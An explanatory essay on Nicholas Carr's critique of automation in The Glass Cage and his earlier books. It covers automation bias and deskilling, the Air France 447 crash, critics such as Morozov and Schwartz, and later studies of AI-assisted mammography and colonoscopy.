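# Nicholas Carr's critique of automation: objections, replies and influence

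## What did Nicholas Carr argue about automation?

Nicholas Carr is an American writer on technology and culture and a former executive editor of *Harvard Business Review*. Since 2008 he has argued that computers change the people who use them, often in ways those people neither choose nor notice. His main work on automation, by which he means using software to do things people once did themselves, is *The Glass Cage* (2014). The title plays on "glass cockpit", the pilots' name for a flight deck full of screens. Pilots who spend whole flights watching screens can lose the ability to fly, and Carr thinks doctors, accountants, drivers and almost everyone with a smartphone now face a similar problem.

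Carr wrote about reading before he wrote about automation. In an *Atlantic* essay, *Is Google Making Us Stupid?* (2008), he said that long articles had once held him for hours, but his concentration now drifted after two or three pages. *The Shallows* (2010), a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize, expanded that complaint into a book about what the internet does to the brain. A second *Atlantic* essay, *All Can Be Lost* (2013), which Carr lists on his own site as "The Great Forgetting", turned to automation and set out much of his later book *The Glass Cage* in short form. In a passage excerpted by the blogger Jim Nielsen, Carr describes three of his books as studies of what happens when people apply industrial measures such as speed and efficiency to thinking, to doing (the subject of *The Glass Cage*) and to communicating.

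### From operator to monitor

Carr's argument starts from the claim that a machine that takes over part of a job changes the whole job, including the roles, attitudes and skills of the people in it. Someone who used to perform a task now enters data, watches a display and waits for something to go wrong. Carr rejects the common assumption that the rest of the job stays the same and that a worker relieved of drudgery has more time for higher things. Researchers call this assumption the substitution myth.

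Carr describes two failings in how people monitor automated systems, both of which psychologists had already named. Automation complacency means letting attention drift because one trusts a machine to work without fault. Automation bias means giving a machine's output too much weight, even against other evidence or one's own senses. Carr's story of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which Evan Selinger and Jathan Sadowski retell in their review of the book for The New Atlantis, shows both. In 1995 the ship's GPS antenna failed and its navigation computer began giving false positions. The crew followed the computer off course for more than thirty hours, despite clear signs of the fault, until the ship ran onto a sandbar. In the *Atlantic* essay, Carr gives the example of radiologists whose software highlights suspicious areas on a mammogram. They may glance too quickly at the other areas and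 miss an early tumour. Carr adds that both failings tend to get worse as the machine gets better, which makes sense, since users have little reason to check a system that almost never fails.

Carr argues that automation causes deskilling, in which people lose a skill, or fail to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. He explains this through the "generation effect", a finding from the late 1970s that people remember words better when they call them to mind than when they just read them. He extends the finding to learning in general, arguing that effort builds knowledge and that software exists largely to remove that effort.

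When a sensor breaks, or a situation arises that the computer's designers didn't anticipate, someone who is inattentive and out of practice has to take over the hardest part of the job.

Carr considers whether automation should replace people altogether. He cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who holds that humans should not be flying planes in the long run, and the investor Vinod Khosla, who expects software to replace primary-care doctors. Carr replies that no machine is infallible, and that systems with more interlocking parts have more ways to fail and faults that are harder to detect. This is a good reply for aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-flight, but it is weaker for any machine that can stop safely by itself, because then nobody has to take over in a hurry.

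### What Carr took from earlier research

Very little of this argument is original to Carr, and he credits his sources. The most important is Lisanne Bainbridge, an engineering psychologist at University College London, who published "Ironies of Automation" in the journal *Automatica* in 1983. She observed that designers regard human operators as unreliable and inefficient, so they automate as much as they can and leave the operator to watch for rare faults. Research on vigilance, going back to radar operators in the Second World War, had shown that people struggle to keep their attention on a stable display for more than half an hour. Operators' skills also deteriorate with disuse. By automating because they think operators are unreliable, designers therefore make them less reliable. Her central point, as Hendrick puts it in *AI Brain Fry, Workslop and the Ironies of Automation*, is that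 the more sophisticated the system, the more demanding the human role within it.

Carr cited Raja Parasuraman, a psychologist at George Mason University, to support his attack on the substitution myth. He quoted a 2010 article in which Parasuraman and a colleague wrote that automation changes human activity, "often in ways unintended and unanticipated by the designers of automation". Carr also took from Parasuraman the idea that a general decline in plane crashes can mask the arrival of "a spectacularly new type of accident".

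The US Federal Aviation Administration had reached a similar view before Carr published either the essay or the book. On 4 January 2013 it issued a one-page safety alert that encouraged airlines to promote manual flying "when appropriate". It had concluded from crash investigations, incident reports and cockpit studies that pilots relied too heavily on automated systems. Carr opens *The Glass Cage* with this notice, so it is one of his sources and not evidence of his influence.

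### Air France 447

Carr's best-known example is Air France flight 447, which left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009. About three and a half hours into the flight, the Airbus A330 was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet with a captain and two first officers aboard, according to *The limits of almost totally safe systems* (2017), a short account on the blog Work in Progress. Carr's argument begins with this arrangement, in which the computer flew the plane and the crew monitored it.

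Carr tells the rest in his *Atlantic* essay. The plane entered a storm, and ice coated its airspeed sensors. The readings went wrong and the autopilot disengaged. Pierre-Cédric Bonin, the first officer at the controls, pulled back on the stick. The plane climbed and lost speed, a stall warning sounded, and Bonin kept pulling even after the sensors had recovered. The wings lost their lift and the plane fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Carr thinks the plane would probably have righted itself if Bonin had let go of the stick.

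France's accident investigators, the BEA, published their *Final Report* in July 2012, and Carr's account follows its sequence of events faithfully. AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012) quotes the causes, beginning with inconsistent airspeed readings, probably due to ice crystals in the probes. These readings led the autopilot to disconnect and the aircraft to switch to "alternate law", a control mode with fewer automatic protections. The crew then made "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The investigators also described the crew's "total loss of cognitive control of the situation", a phrase that Carr's publisher borrowed for its description of the book. The publisher was less careful about the cause, giving "the reason for the crash" as the autopilot having "routinely switched itself off", when the iced probes had caused the disconnection.

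Carr's account in the essay leaves out some facts. The captain had left the cockpit before the trouble began. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* recounts that Airbus and Air France already knew the probes were deficient and had started replacing them two days before the crash. Europe's aviation safety agency had confirmed how severe such icing failures were but had decided not to make the replacement mandatory. So the crash also fits a more familiar pattern, in which a regulator knows about a defect but doesn't require a fix.

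The case only partly fits Carr's argument. The handover and the failure that followed are clear, but the loss of skill is an inference. Carr notes that a pilot on a typical passenger flight holds the controls for about three minutes. Lack of practice is a plausible reason for what Bonin did, but the control inputs alone cannot show why he made them. The case is a poor example of automation bias, because the crew disregarded a correct warning. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the pilots never mentioned it. Carr has better evidence for lapses of attention in the crash he pairs with this one, a commuter flight that came down near Buffalo in February 2009 and killed fifty people. American investigators found a significant breakdown in the pilots' monitoring on that flight.

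Oliver, Calvard and Potočnik (2017) conclude in *Lessons from the Air France 447 Disaster* that a system with very high safety standards can quickly go out of control when it meets something unusual. This is close to Carr's conclusion, but it doesn't depend on any one pilot being out of practice.

### Accidents, skill and fulfilment

Carr claims in the book that automation creates new kinds of accidents, erodes skill, and makes work and life less fulfilling. An answer to one of these claims may not answer the others.

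Carr's claim is about what kind of accidents happen, not how many. He grants that autopilots have made flying safer, so a falling crash rate does not refute him. He needs to show that some crashes happen because people now monitor the system instead of operating it, and that better design could prevent those crashes.

Carr supports his claim that automation erodes skill with experiments as well as examples from aviation. In 2005 the Dutch psychologist Christof van Nimwegen began testing two groups on a puzzle in which players ferry five yellow and five blue balls across a river, never letting one colour outnumber the other. One group had software that highlighted the permissible moves, while the other had no help. The assisted players were quicker at the start, but as the test went on the unassisted players planned better and made fewer mistakes. Eight months later, those who had learned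 without help finished the puzzle almost twice as fast as the others.

Carr also cites an Australian study of accountants at three international firms. Two firms used software that recommended which business risks to include in a client's audit file, while the third firm's software gave accountants a list to choose from themselves. The accountants with the less helpful software showed a significantly stronger understanding of risk on a test of expertise. This result is suggestive, but firms also differ in whom they hire and how they train them. Both studies concern people who may never have built up a skill, so their findings do not necessarily apply to people who lose a skill they already had, such as pilots who forget how to fly.

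Carr's claim about fulfilment is the most personal of the three. He recalls learning to drive in a Subaru with a manual gearbox and longing for an automatic, but becoming bored some time after he got one. He explains this using the work of the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who used the word "flow" for complete absorption in a difficult task with clear goals. In the 1980s Csikszentmihalyi and Judith LeFevre gave pagers to a hundred workers from five businesses around Chicago. The pagers beeped at seven random moments a day for a week, and each time the workers recorded what they were doing and how they felt. They reported better feelings at work than at leisure, yet at work they wished they were doing something else. Among their leisure activities, driving gave them the most flow. Carr concludes that people misjudge what will satisfy them, and so gladly hand over tasks they would find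 satisfying. The study compared work with leisure, however, and Carr himself extends its findings to the difference between automated and manual work.

Carr also uses the Yerkes-Dodson curve, named after two psychologists who trained mice with electric shocks and found that they learned best when the shocks were moderate. The curve shows performance rising with stimulation to a peak and then falling. Mattathias Schwartz, in MIT Technology Review's *Love of Labor* (2014), calls it the centrepiece of the book. A person with too little to do is at the low end of the curve, listless and withdrawn, and Carr wants software to keep people near the peak. He also uses the curve to link everyday boredom to panic in an emergency, since the user of an automated system that fails can go from having almost nothing to do to having far too much, without stopping at the moderate level where people perform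 best.

Schwartz observes that flow is hard to measure and harder to define. Carr likewise admits that the losses he fears, such as a waning of agency or an erosion of effort, can't be measured. Readers who have never missed driving a manual car will find this part of the book the least convincing. Better machines would not remove this concern, though. A flawless autopilot would end the accidents and make rusty flying skills matter less, but the pilot would still spend the day watching a screen.

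### Human-centred automation

The Wall Street Journal ran a 2014 essay by Carr as *Automation Makes Us Dumb*, a title blunter than his position. He told Michigan Public (2014) that the lesson "isn't that automation is bad", but that people have to be wise about how they automate and when they refuse to. He recommends human-centred automation, by which he means design that keeps people active and practised instead of leaving them to monitor the machine. Designers would start with the strengths and limits of the people involved, then decide what the machine should do. A passage quoted in strategy+business' *Automation's Adverse Effects* describes the aim as keeping workers "engaged, active, and alert".

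One such design is an autopilot that returns control to the pilots at frequent but irregular intervals. The pilots cannot predict the next handover, so they have to keep following the flight, and each handover gives them practice at flying by hand. This design would probably have helped the crew of Air France 447 less than one might expect, because flying by hand in normal conditions is poor preparation for flying with unreliable airspeed readings.

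In medicine, Carr prefers software that critiques a doctor's decision after the doctor has made it. Today's decision-support software typically proposes a diagnosis or treatment for the doctor to accept or reject, which encourages automation bias. Under Carr's preferred design, the doctor still has to do the reasoning and the patient also gets a second opinion.

Bulajewski, in *What Drives Automation?*, points out that this is an odd use of the term "human-centred". Bulajewski is a user-experience designer, and in that field the phrase usually means fitting the technology to the user and removing every obstacle between the user and the goal. Carr wants to keep some of the obstacles, and he admires video games because they make players fail, learn and try again. He admits in the *Atlantic* essay that "learning requires inefficiency", and he expects that businesses would rarely accept that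 tradeoff and that individuals, too, will usually pick the program that lightens their load.

### Generative AI

Carr extended the argument to chatbots in *The Myth of Automated Learning* (2025), an essay on his site New Cartographies. He thinks people who worry about students cheating with AI overlook the larger harm, which is that the students stop learning. A teacher assigns an essay so that the student will read critically, combine evidence and form an argument. The teacher uses the finished paper only to judge whether the student did that work, and the student can throw it away once it is graded. Generative AI lets a student produce the paper without doing the work. Carr writes that "a B student can produce A work while turning into a C student," meaning that the student performs better with AI but worse without it.

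Carr had already laid the groundwork for this in *The Glass Cage*, where he allowed that a pocket calculator frees the mind for harder mathematics, but only for someone who has first learned arithmetic. For anyone else it is a black box that produces numbers. Unlike pilots, students have no settled skill to fall back on, and they are harmed even when there is no emergency. Nielsen's notes on the essay include a vivid comment, though from only one student, who could not go ten seconds without the chatbot while doing assignments and knew they weren't learning.

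His other writing on AI has partly moved away from the subject of skill. In *Writing, Friction, and Ghoulish AI*, Leake (2025) interviewed him about a theme from his earlier work, technologies that turn demanding activities into frictionless ones. In *Against Compression* (2025), he objects to the idea of artificial general intelligence because he says it reduces intelligence to finding patterns and rules and leaves out imagination and contemplation. In *The Erasive Age* (2025), he warns that people who let AI shape their words and perceptions help to erase culture, the past and themselves. In "Is AI the Paperclip?" (2026), he discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent machine that turns all the world's resources into paperclips. Carr reads it as a fable about how people are now stripping the world of resources to make AI.

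## Is Carr a determinist or a nostalgist, and does he leave out politics?

Few of Carr's reviewers deny that pilots get rusty or that people trust their screens too much. They object more to his explanations and to what he leaves out. Some call him a technological determinist, and others think he misses the tools he grew up with. The writer Evgeny Morozov thinks Carr mistakes a political problem for a design problem.

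### Determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology shapes society by its own logic, with little room for human choice. The strong form holds that technical progress is outside anyone's control and is the main cause of historical change. The weak form accepts that money, politics and individual decisions affect which tools people adopt, but holds that widespread tools push people in directions they did not choose and that the alternatives become hard to maintain. Instrumentalists reject both forms and hold that tools are neutral and serve whatever ends their users have.

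In *The Shallows*, Carr discusses both extremes. He illustrates the strong form of determinism with Marshall McLuhan's description of humans as "the sex organs of the machine world", who exist to help machines reproduce. On the other side, he mentions the Amish, who shun cars, and Japan, which effectively banned firearms for two centuries to preserve samurai culture. He openly takes the weak form of determinism, which lies between the two. He calls it an overstatement to say that technology progresses autonomously, but he can't believe that people "chose" the clock or the map, let alone their side effects, and he concludes that progress "has its own logic".

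Several critics of Carr's work on reading and the internet called him a determinist. *Carr's The Shallows* (2010), a review on the blog Wordyard, argues that Carr asks what the internet is doing to people and neglects what people are doing with it, which makes them victims. Prospect's *Losing our minds to the web* calls him a determinist because he assumes that a tool will affect its users "in a certain way", and adds that such determinism has gone out of fashion in academia. Being out of fashion doesn't make a view wrong, and the definition is so loose that it would also cover an engineer who says a badly placed switch causes errors. *Experiencing* (2012), a post on the blog The Hammock Papers, criticizes a claim that fits the charge better, that printing produced more intensive reading and so more reflective thought. The post calls this "hyperbolic techno-determinism" because it gives one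 technology a single effect regardless of who uses it.

Rob Lucas examined the case of print more carefully in New Left Review in 2012. Around 1450, he points out, many Europeans besides Gutenberg were trying to reproduce text mechanically. Commercial producers had already been making manuscripts in growing quantities since the end of the 12th century, for a reading public that had formed around the new universities. The Romans also knew the water-wheel as a possible source of power, but Europe took it up seriously only in the later feudal period. The existence of an invention therefore cannot explain why it spreads.

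Lucas doesn't accuse Carr of the strong form of determinism. He notes that Carr anticipated the charge and replied that people choose their tools from day to day, but humanity as a whole never chose its technological path. Lucas accepts this but complains that Carr never weighs technology against the other things that shape minds, such as war, city life, schooling, family and work. Carr's account contains only a user and a device, which Lucas calls the standpoint of the interface designer. He thinks this standpoint is adequate for studying how someone reads a web page, but not for explaining a cultural decline. People with insecure jobs and no separation between work and home would find it hard to read deeply no matter what device they owned.

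*The Glass Cage* came out two years later, and Lucas's objection applies to parts of it. When Carr compares people who solve a puzzle with and without software, he needs to consider little beyond the user and the device. But he also makes much larger claims. In *The love that lays the swale in rows*, an essay he adapted from the book, Carr reports that in the first decade of the century the number of Americans taking drugs for depression or anxiety rose by nearly a quarter, and the suicide rate among the middle-aged by nearly 30 per cent. He grants that the causes are many and poorly understood, then suggests that one of them may be the pursuit of a "frictionless existence". He gives no evidence that this pursuit contributed to either increase, or of how much.

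Carr has a better defence against the charge of fatalism. In the same essay he writes that a robotic harvester with an empty driver's seat is as much a product of human thought as a scythe, and that people who treat machines as an alien force are shirking responsibility. "Resistance is never futile," he adds. Selinger and Sadowski (2014), in their New Atlantis review *The Tools of Their Tools*, read him as rejecting both determinism and the idea that tools are neutral. On their reading, tools incline people towards particular behaviour, but when technology limits people's freedom, it is usually because other people or institutions are using it for their own ends, often to gain power.

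This reading is fair, although Carr's wording doesn't always fit it. Selinger and Sadowski quote his remark that people "seem fated" to learn what pilots already know about glass cockpits. He is more careful in his foreword to a later book by Brett Frischmann and Selinger, where he borrows the historian Thomas Hughes's term "technological momentum" for a force that pulls people along but which they can counter. Carr is therefore a weak determinist, as is almost anyone who thinks design matters.

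### Choice and coercion

Mattathias Schwartz makes nearly the opposite complaint in MIT Technology Review. He thinks Carr spends most of *The Glass Cage* treating automation as a matter of "unenlightened personal choices", when adoption is often not fully voluntary. He gives the example of Facebook, which becomes harder to opt out of once most people have joined. He finds Carr's idea of resistance docile, because it amounts to a photographer who shoots on film and an architect who brainstorms on paper.

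Self, a novelist, also thinks Carr expects too much of people. In his Spectator review, *March of the robots*, he argues that the pursuit of profit makes automation "ineluctable" under late capitalism, and that Carr's appeals to the human soul will not stop it. This makes Self more of a determinist than Carr.

Critics accuse Carr of leaving people both too little choice and too much. Both complaints have some basis, because he describes the harm as something tools do to people but tends to describe the remedy as individuals choosing well. His best example is a photographer who switched eagerly to digital cameras. After a few months the man found that he was taking a slew of pictures and composing them afterwards on a computer. The results didn't move him, and he went back to film. Carr likens him to the Luddites, the English machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century, for taking control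 of how he worked.

But the photographer was a freelancer who could use whatever camera he liked. Airline pilots fly under company rules, and the accountants in the Australian study Carr cites used their firms' software. They can't adopt the photographer's solution, and coercion matters even more in their cases than in Schwartz's example of Facebook.

### Nostalgia

Schwartz also sees nostalgia in the book, for example in its treatment of maps. Carr complains that GPS is "not designed to deepen our involvement with our surroundings". Schwartz replies that paper maps weren't either. Their makers, like the makers of GPS, wanted to get people to a destination with the least possible hassle, and anyone who enjoys unfolding a map can still turn the GPS off.

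Schwartz is right about what maps are for, but people can learn things from a tool that its makers never meant to teach. Carr had made this point about maps in *The Shallows*, where he called the more abstract thinking they encouraged a by-product. Unlike someone following spoken directions, someone with a paper map has to work out where they are and which way they are facing. Carr should have criticized what GPS leaves its users unable to do, without bringing in the designers' intentions.

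Connected Learning Alliance's *The Technophobe's Dilemma* (2014) argues that the machines Carr wants to protect from automation are themselves very new. Carr warns that automation changes "who we are", but the profession of pilot is barely a century old, since the Wright brothers first flew in 1903. If tools change who people are, the arrival of the car must have changed them far more than the later switch from manual to automatic gearboxes, so it is unclear why anyone should defend the manual gearbox. According to the review, Carr avoids this question by singling out computers and software, so that an older aeroplane doesn't count as automation, and by romanticising what came before.

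In Christianity Today's *The View from the Glass Cage*, Alan Jacobs, who admires the book, also asks how far back one should go. The first pilots had no altimeter and no instrument to show the angle of the plane, and nobody wants the captain of a 747 to fly like that. Jacobs notes that Carr gives no detailed answer.

Carr's claims about accidents and skill can be judged by what the task requires, rather than by what people did in the past. People need to stay good at whatever the machine may suddenly hand back to them, so a pilot must be able to fly by hand. An automatic gearbox never hands the gears back, so a driver who has forgotten how to use a clutch is in no danger. The story of the Subaru can support only Carr's claim about fulfilment, and his only argument there is that he enjoyed the old car more. Tow Center's *Traps of Styles and Tactics*, a guide to the failings of technology critics,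 lists his longing for the stick shift as a personal gripe that he generalises.

In *‘The Glass Cage’ review*, for The Verge, Josh Dzieza shares some of the nostalgia but isn't worried. He admits that after years of living in New York, he still often leaves the subway and follows his phone's blue arrow a block in the wrong direction. But the phone lets him explore more new places without getting lost. He argues that every tool fosters some skills and lets others lapse, and that most of the losses Carr describes are either good trades or faults that designers can fix.

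Carr would accept the general principle but disagrees about this trade, because he thinks automated systems require so little of their users that no new skill makes up for the old one. Dzieza's phone gave him access to new places, which is a real gain, though not a skill, and he is entitled to think it worth the loss. The judgement is harder when one person's convenience deprives other people of something. Carr's example is the Inuit, who found their way by winds, snowdrifts, stars and currents and have lately come to rely on GPS. Jacobs grants that they may be safer for it, but points out that they now have less reason to teach the old methods to the next generation. Their grandchildren will not be able to follow Schwartz's suggestion and turn the GPS off unless someone has taught them to navigate without it.

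Even so, Carr doesn't ask the Inuit to give up GPS or farmers to take up the scythe. The Connected Learning Alliance's review concedes that he wants better software, such as systems that monitor the operator as well as the task. The review treats this as a weakness, since even Carr cannot imagine a world without automation, but it is better evidence that he isn't asking for one. Human-centred automation often needs more complex software than the kind it would replace. Carr says he judges a tool, old or new, by whether it enlarges or diminishes the person using it. He praises the scythe as an innovation because it let people mow standing up instead of stooping with the older sickle.

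### Morozov's political objection

In *The Taming of Tech Criticism*, a review of *The Glass Cage* for The Baffler, Morozov (2015) attacks technology criticism as a whole, including his own earlier work. He accepts that too much automation can erode skill, but he thinks critics like Carr blame bad ideas about technology when they should blame economic structures. His example is a smart rubbish bin that uploads photographs of its contents to Facebook. A critic can read the bin as evidence of its inventors' confused philosophy, when they may simply have taken advantage of a European Commission subsidy.

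Carr's story about the Subaru compares driving a normal car with riding in a self-driving one, and Morozov asks why those are the only options. He sees no evidence that people in countries with excellent public transport, such as Denmark, feel mentally deskilled when they board an automated metro train. He argues that by leaving out trains, Carr replaces a debate about what transport is for and how to pay for it with a comparison of how it feels to use two kinds of car.

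Morozov makes a similar point about jobs. Carr uses Csikszentmihalyi's research to argue that people are happier at work than they realise and waste their leisure. Morozov replies that learning a language or playing chess might provide just as much flow if people had more free time. Trade unions and left-wing parties once fought for that time and won limits on working hours. Now, he says, people look to Google to save them a little time each day.

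Carr writes of a "misguided desire for release from what we perceive as toil", but Morozov thinks many people automate out of necessity, because they lack time. A less intelligent microwave is no help to someone who would like to cook but has no time. If he is right, skill becomes a luxury. People rich enough not to work can cook elaborate dinners, make their own clothes and watch their own children, while the poor make do with virtual substitutes. Morozov calls this implication sinister and faults Carr for not drawing it.

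Carr says repeatedly that technology companies are after money, yet his remedy requires them to build and sell software that demands more effort from their customers. Morozov thinks that either Carr knows the remedy won't work, or he believes that customers will give up their love of automation and make the harder product profitable.

Even where Carr finds real deskilling, Morozov asks who is worse off. For example, Carr worries that automation is eroding the skills of financial professionals, but Morozov, who has in mind the harm they do to everyone else, asks why this isn't good news.

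### Carr's reply

Carr replied on his blog, Rough Type, in *Evgeny Morozov has a litmus test for technology critics*. He agrees that the American debate would gain from more radical voices, but accuses Morozov of wanting to hear no others. Morozov had written that criticism without a radical project of social transformation "simply doesn't have the goods". Carr calls this an ideological test, and complains that Morozov never defines the politics a critic needs to pass it. He defends a plural criticism with room for his own phenomenological tradition, which starts from how tools shape people's experience. He argues that attention to the personal doesn't take time away from the political.

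This is a good answer to Morozov's general thesis. Carr also says Morozov ignored his discussion of the politics of progress, and the book supports this. *Dawn of the automatic age*, an excerpt Carr posted for Labor Day, describes how the machinery Ford installed in 1946 to move parts along the line took control of the pace of work away from the workers. Strikes were common in those years, and military and industrial planners saw automation as a way to shift power from workers to management. *Fortune* magazine noted that machines "never demand higher wages". Elsewhere, Carr doubts that today's technology moguls would ever agree to redistribute enough wealth to support the people their machines put out of work.

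The reply doesn't mention public transport, lack of time, skill as a luxury or the conflict between profit and better design. Carr partly answers the point about free time in the book, where he cites the philosopher Hannah Arendt. She feared that automation would produce a society of labourers without labour, miserable because they knew no other way to measure their worth. But Arendt was describing a society organised around paid work, and Morozov complains that Carr takes that organisation for granted.

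Morozov says his explanation of why people automate is more plausible than Carr's, but he gives no evidence for it. Neither laziness nor a shortage of time explains why an airline pilot uses the autopilot.

The argument about profit is the most damaging to Carr because he partly concedes it, having already admitted that businesses would rarely accept the inefficiency that learning requires. But Morozov assumes that only customers and companies can change a product. In aviation, a regulator can also press for change, and Carr opens his book with one urging airlines to promote manual flying, though this doesn't help people who are losing their sense of direction because they rely on a phone.

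Jacobs defended Carr on the website of The New Atlantis. He doubts that every book should have to pass a political test, and imagines Morozov demanding that a writer on Bach denounce the music industry. He then argues that Carr would pass anyway, since people who cannot function without automation are in no position to resist the political and economic order. That may be so, but Jacobs gives no example of anyone whose practical skills made them politically bolder.

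*Tech Criticism! What is it Good For?*, by Michael Sacasas, argues that any political response to technology should be democratic, and that even a partial analysis helps the public deliberate. Sacasas also addresses the point about luxury, which Carr had not. He borrows an example from the writer Matthew Crawford, who found the business-class lounge at Charles de Gaulle Airport silent and free of advertisements, while the passengers outside had the usual noise. Sacasas concedes that technology criticism risks becoming "life-coaching for the wealthy".

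Carr can't dismiss every complaint of this kind as a litmus test. Dzieza shows no sign of a radical programme, and he too wanted more about jobs and inequality. He writes that sixty years before his review, five well-paid professionals staffed a passenger flight. By 2014 there were two, and their wages had declined steadily as automation increased. Carr writes less about these losses of jobs and pay than about pilots' loss of practice.

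## Did Carr choose his evidence selectively, and what have later tests found?

Flying became much safer during the decades when those cockpit jobs disappeared. Carr acknowledges this in *The Glass Cage*, but some critics think he moves on too quickly to the crashes. This is the strongest evidence for the charge that he selects his evidence, although the supporting figures come from his own book.

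### Air safety

Carr reports that more than seven billion people boarded US commercial flights from 2002 through 2011, and 153 of them died in crashes. From 1962 through 1971, 1.3 billion people flew and 1,696 died. He converts these totals to two deaths per million passengers for the later decade and 133 per million for the earlier one. The Connected Learning Alliance's reviewer noticed that the first rate is a hundred times too high. The second is too. The correct rates are about 2 and 130 deaths per 100 million passengers. Because the error inflates both rates equally, the comparison still holds, and the risk to each passenger fell roughly sixtyfold.

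The reviewer calls the fall "tenfold", which is about right for the number of deaths. But more than five times as many people were flying in the later decade, so the figure greatly understates the gain in safety.

Carr doesn't claim that automation has made flying more dangerous overall, which is the only view these figures refute. He attributes safer flying to automation as well as better aircraft, airline safety routines, crew training and air traffic control. The reviewer concludes that automation makes flying safer, which may well be true, but the figures can't show it because the other factors changed too. They also don't measure how well pilots fly by hand. Pilots could have become steadily worse at it while the death rate fell, if better equipment gave them fewer emergencies to handle.

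It is also hard to tell from totals this small which kinds of accident are becoming more common. The 2009 crash near Buffalo accounts for about a third of the 153 deaths. Anyone arguing that automation has produced a new type of accident has to rely on a few cases, as Carr does. His fault is that he gives the safety record too little emphasis. The reviewer complains that he barely mentions it again after this passage, and readers who remember only the crashes will misjudge the risk.

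As Schwartz points out in MIT Technology Review, Carr eventually tells readers that Airbus planes and Boeing's more pilot-oriented planes have more or less identical safety records. If leaving more control with the pilot prevented crashes, Boeing should do better. This is a weak test of Carr's remedy, because neither company's autopilot hands control back to the pilot at irregular intervals, which is what he recommends doing. But Carr can't use accident statistics to support the more pilot-oriented design. He could still favour it for the pilots' sake, since the equal records suggest that passengers would lose little by it. In any case, Schwartz thinks the book is mainly about how it feels to live in an automated world.

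### The quarrel over *The Shallows*

Carr had already faced this charge in June 2010, when the science writer Jonah Lehrer reviewed *The Shallows* for The New York Times. Lehrer accused him of neglecting most of the research, which Lehrer thought showed that the internet and related technologies were good for the mind. Lehrer cited experiments in which video games improved players' visual attention, and a 2009 study from the University of California, Los Angeles, in which searching Google produced more activity than reading did in a part of the brain involved in selective attention and deliberate analysis.

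Carr does discuss that study in the book. He reads the extra activity as a sign of distraction, because a person who keeps evaluating links has less attention left for the text. He also grants that screens sharpen some visual skills, but cites the psychologist Patricia Greenfield, who thought those gains came at the expense of deeper kinds of thinking. He and Lehrer disagreed mainly about what the evidence meant.

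Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, objected in the same newspaper a week later that if electronic media were damaging people's intelligence, the quality of science would be plummeting, and it wasn't. Carr replied on Rough Type that Pinker offered mostly opinions and anecdotes. He also rejected Pinker's suggestion that people needn't worry about the effects of electronic media because every experience changes the brain. Carr has the stronger case here, because the output of science as a whole is weak evidence of whether individual scientists can still concentrate, just as the death rate for air travel is weak evidence of whether individual pilots can still fly by hand.

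### Doctors with and without AI

The tests most directly relevant to Carr's claims came later and used AI tools that researchers could switch on and off. Such tests can measure both assisted performance, which is how well a person does a task with the tool, and unaided performance, which is how well the same person does it without the tool. A tool can improve assisted performance while damaging unaided performance.

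Carr warned that radiologists might glance too quickly at the parts of a mammogram their software didn't highlight. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the full results of a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8 per cent, and false alarms did not increase with AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, though the difference was not statistically significant. Radiologists using AI may have overlooked some cancers outside the highlighted areas, but they found more overall, so Carr's worry about assisted performance looks misplaced.

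But to tell whether unaided reading has got worse since the AI arrived, researchers need a measurement from before it arrived, not just a comparison of readings made with and without AI in the same period.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps at the end of 2021. The doctors averaged almost 28 years of experience. Afterwards the AI was on for some days and off for others, so they still performed some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648 unaided procedures. With the AI on, the rate was 25.3 per cent.

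In the later period, the detection rate was 22.4 per cent without AI and 25.3 per cent with it. The assisted rate was no better than the doctors' unaided rate a few months earlier. Someone who had only the later figures would miss the decline in unaided performance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already slipped.

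Another possible explanation is that the patients changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures nearly doubled. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen with or without AI. The low detection rate in AI-assisted procedures fits this explanation rather well. However, the fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The doctors also found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before. Detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had initially been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good few months.

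Even if the fall is real, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. To discount other causes, Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in skill over such a short time. But the same argument makes it hard to believe that the doctors forgot in three months what they had practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without AI, which is closer to automation complacency and may be easier to reverse. They cite an earlier mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they merely expected AI support.

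In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more benign reading. They argue that when a tool takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and attend to others, which becomes unsafe only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the tool fails. They want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately and to schedule periods of work with the AI off, a proposal very like the autopilot Carr recommends. Budzyń and two co-authors replied that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses. They also cited a 2016 study as evidence that excessive automation had diminished pilots' manual skills. Carr needs this kind of measurement to support his aviation argument, because accident statistics can't provide it.

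For a while, the Polish study was almost the only direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other. Computer scientists have paid the subject even less attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling.

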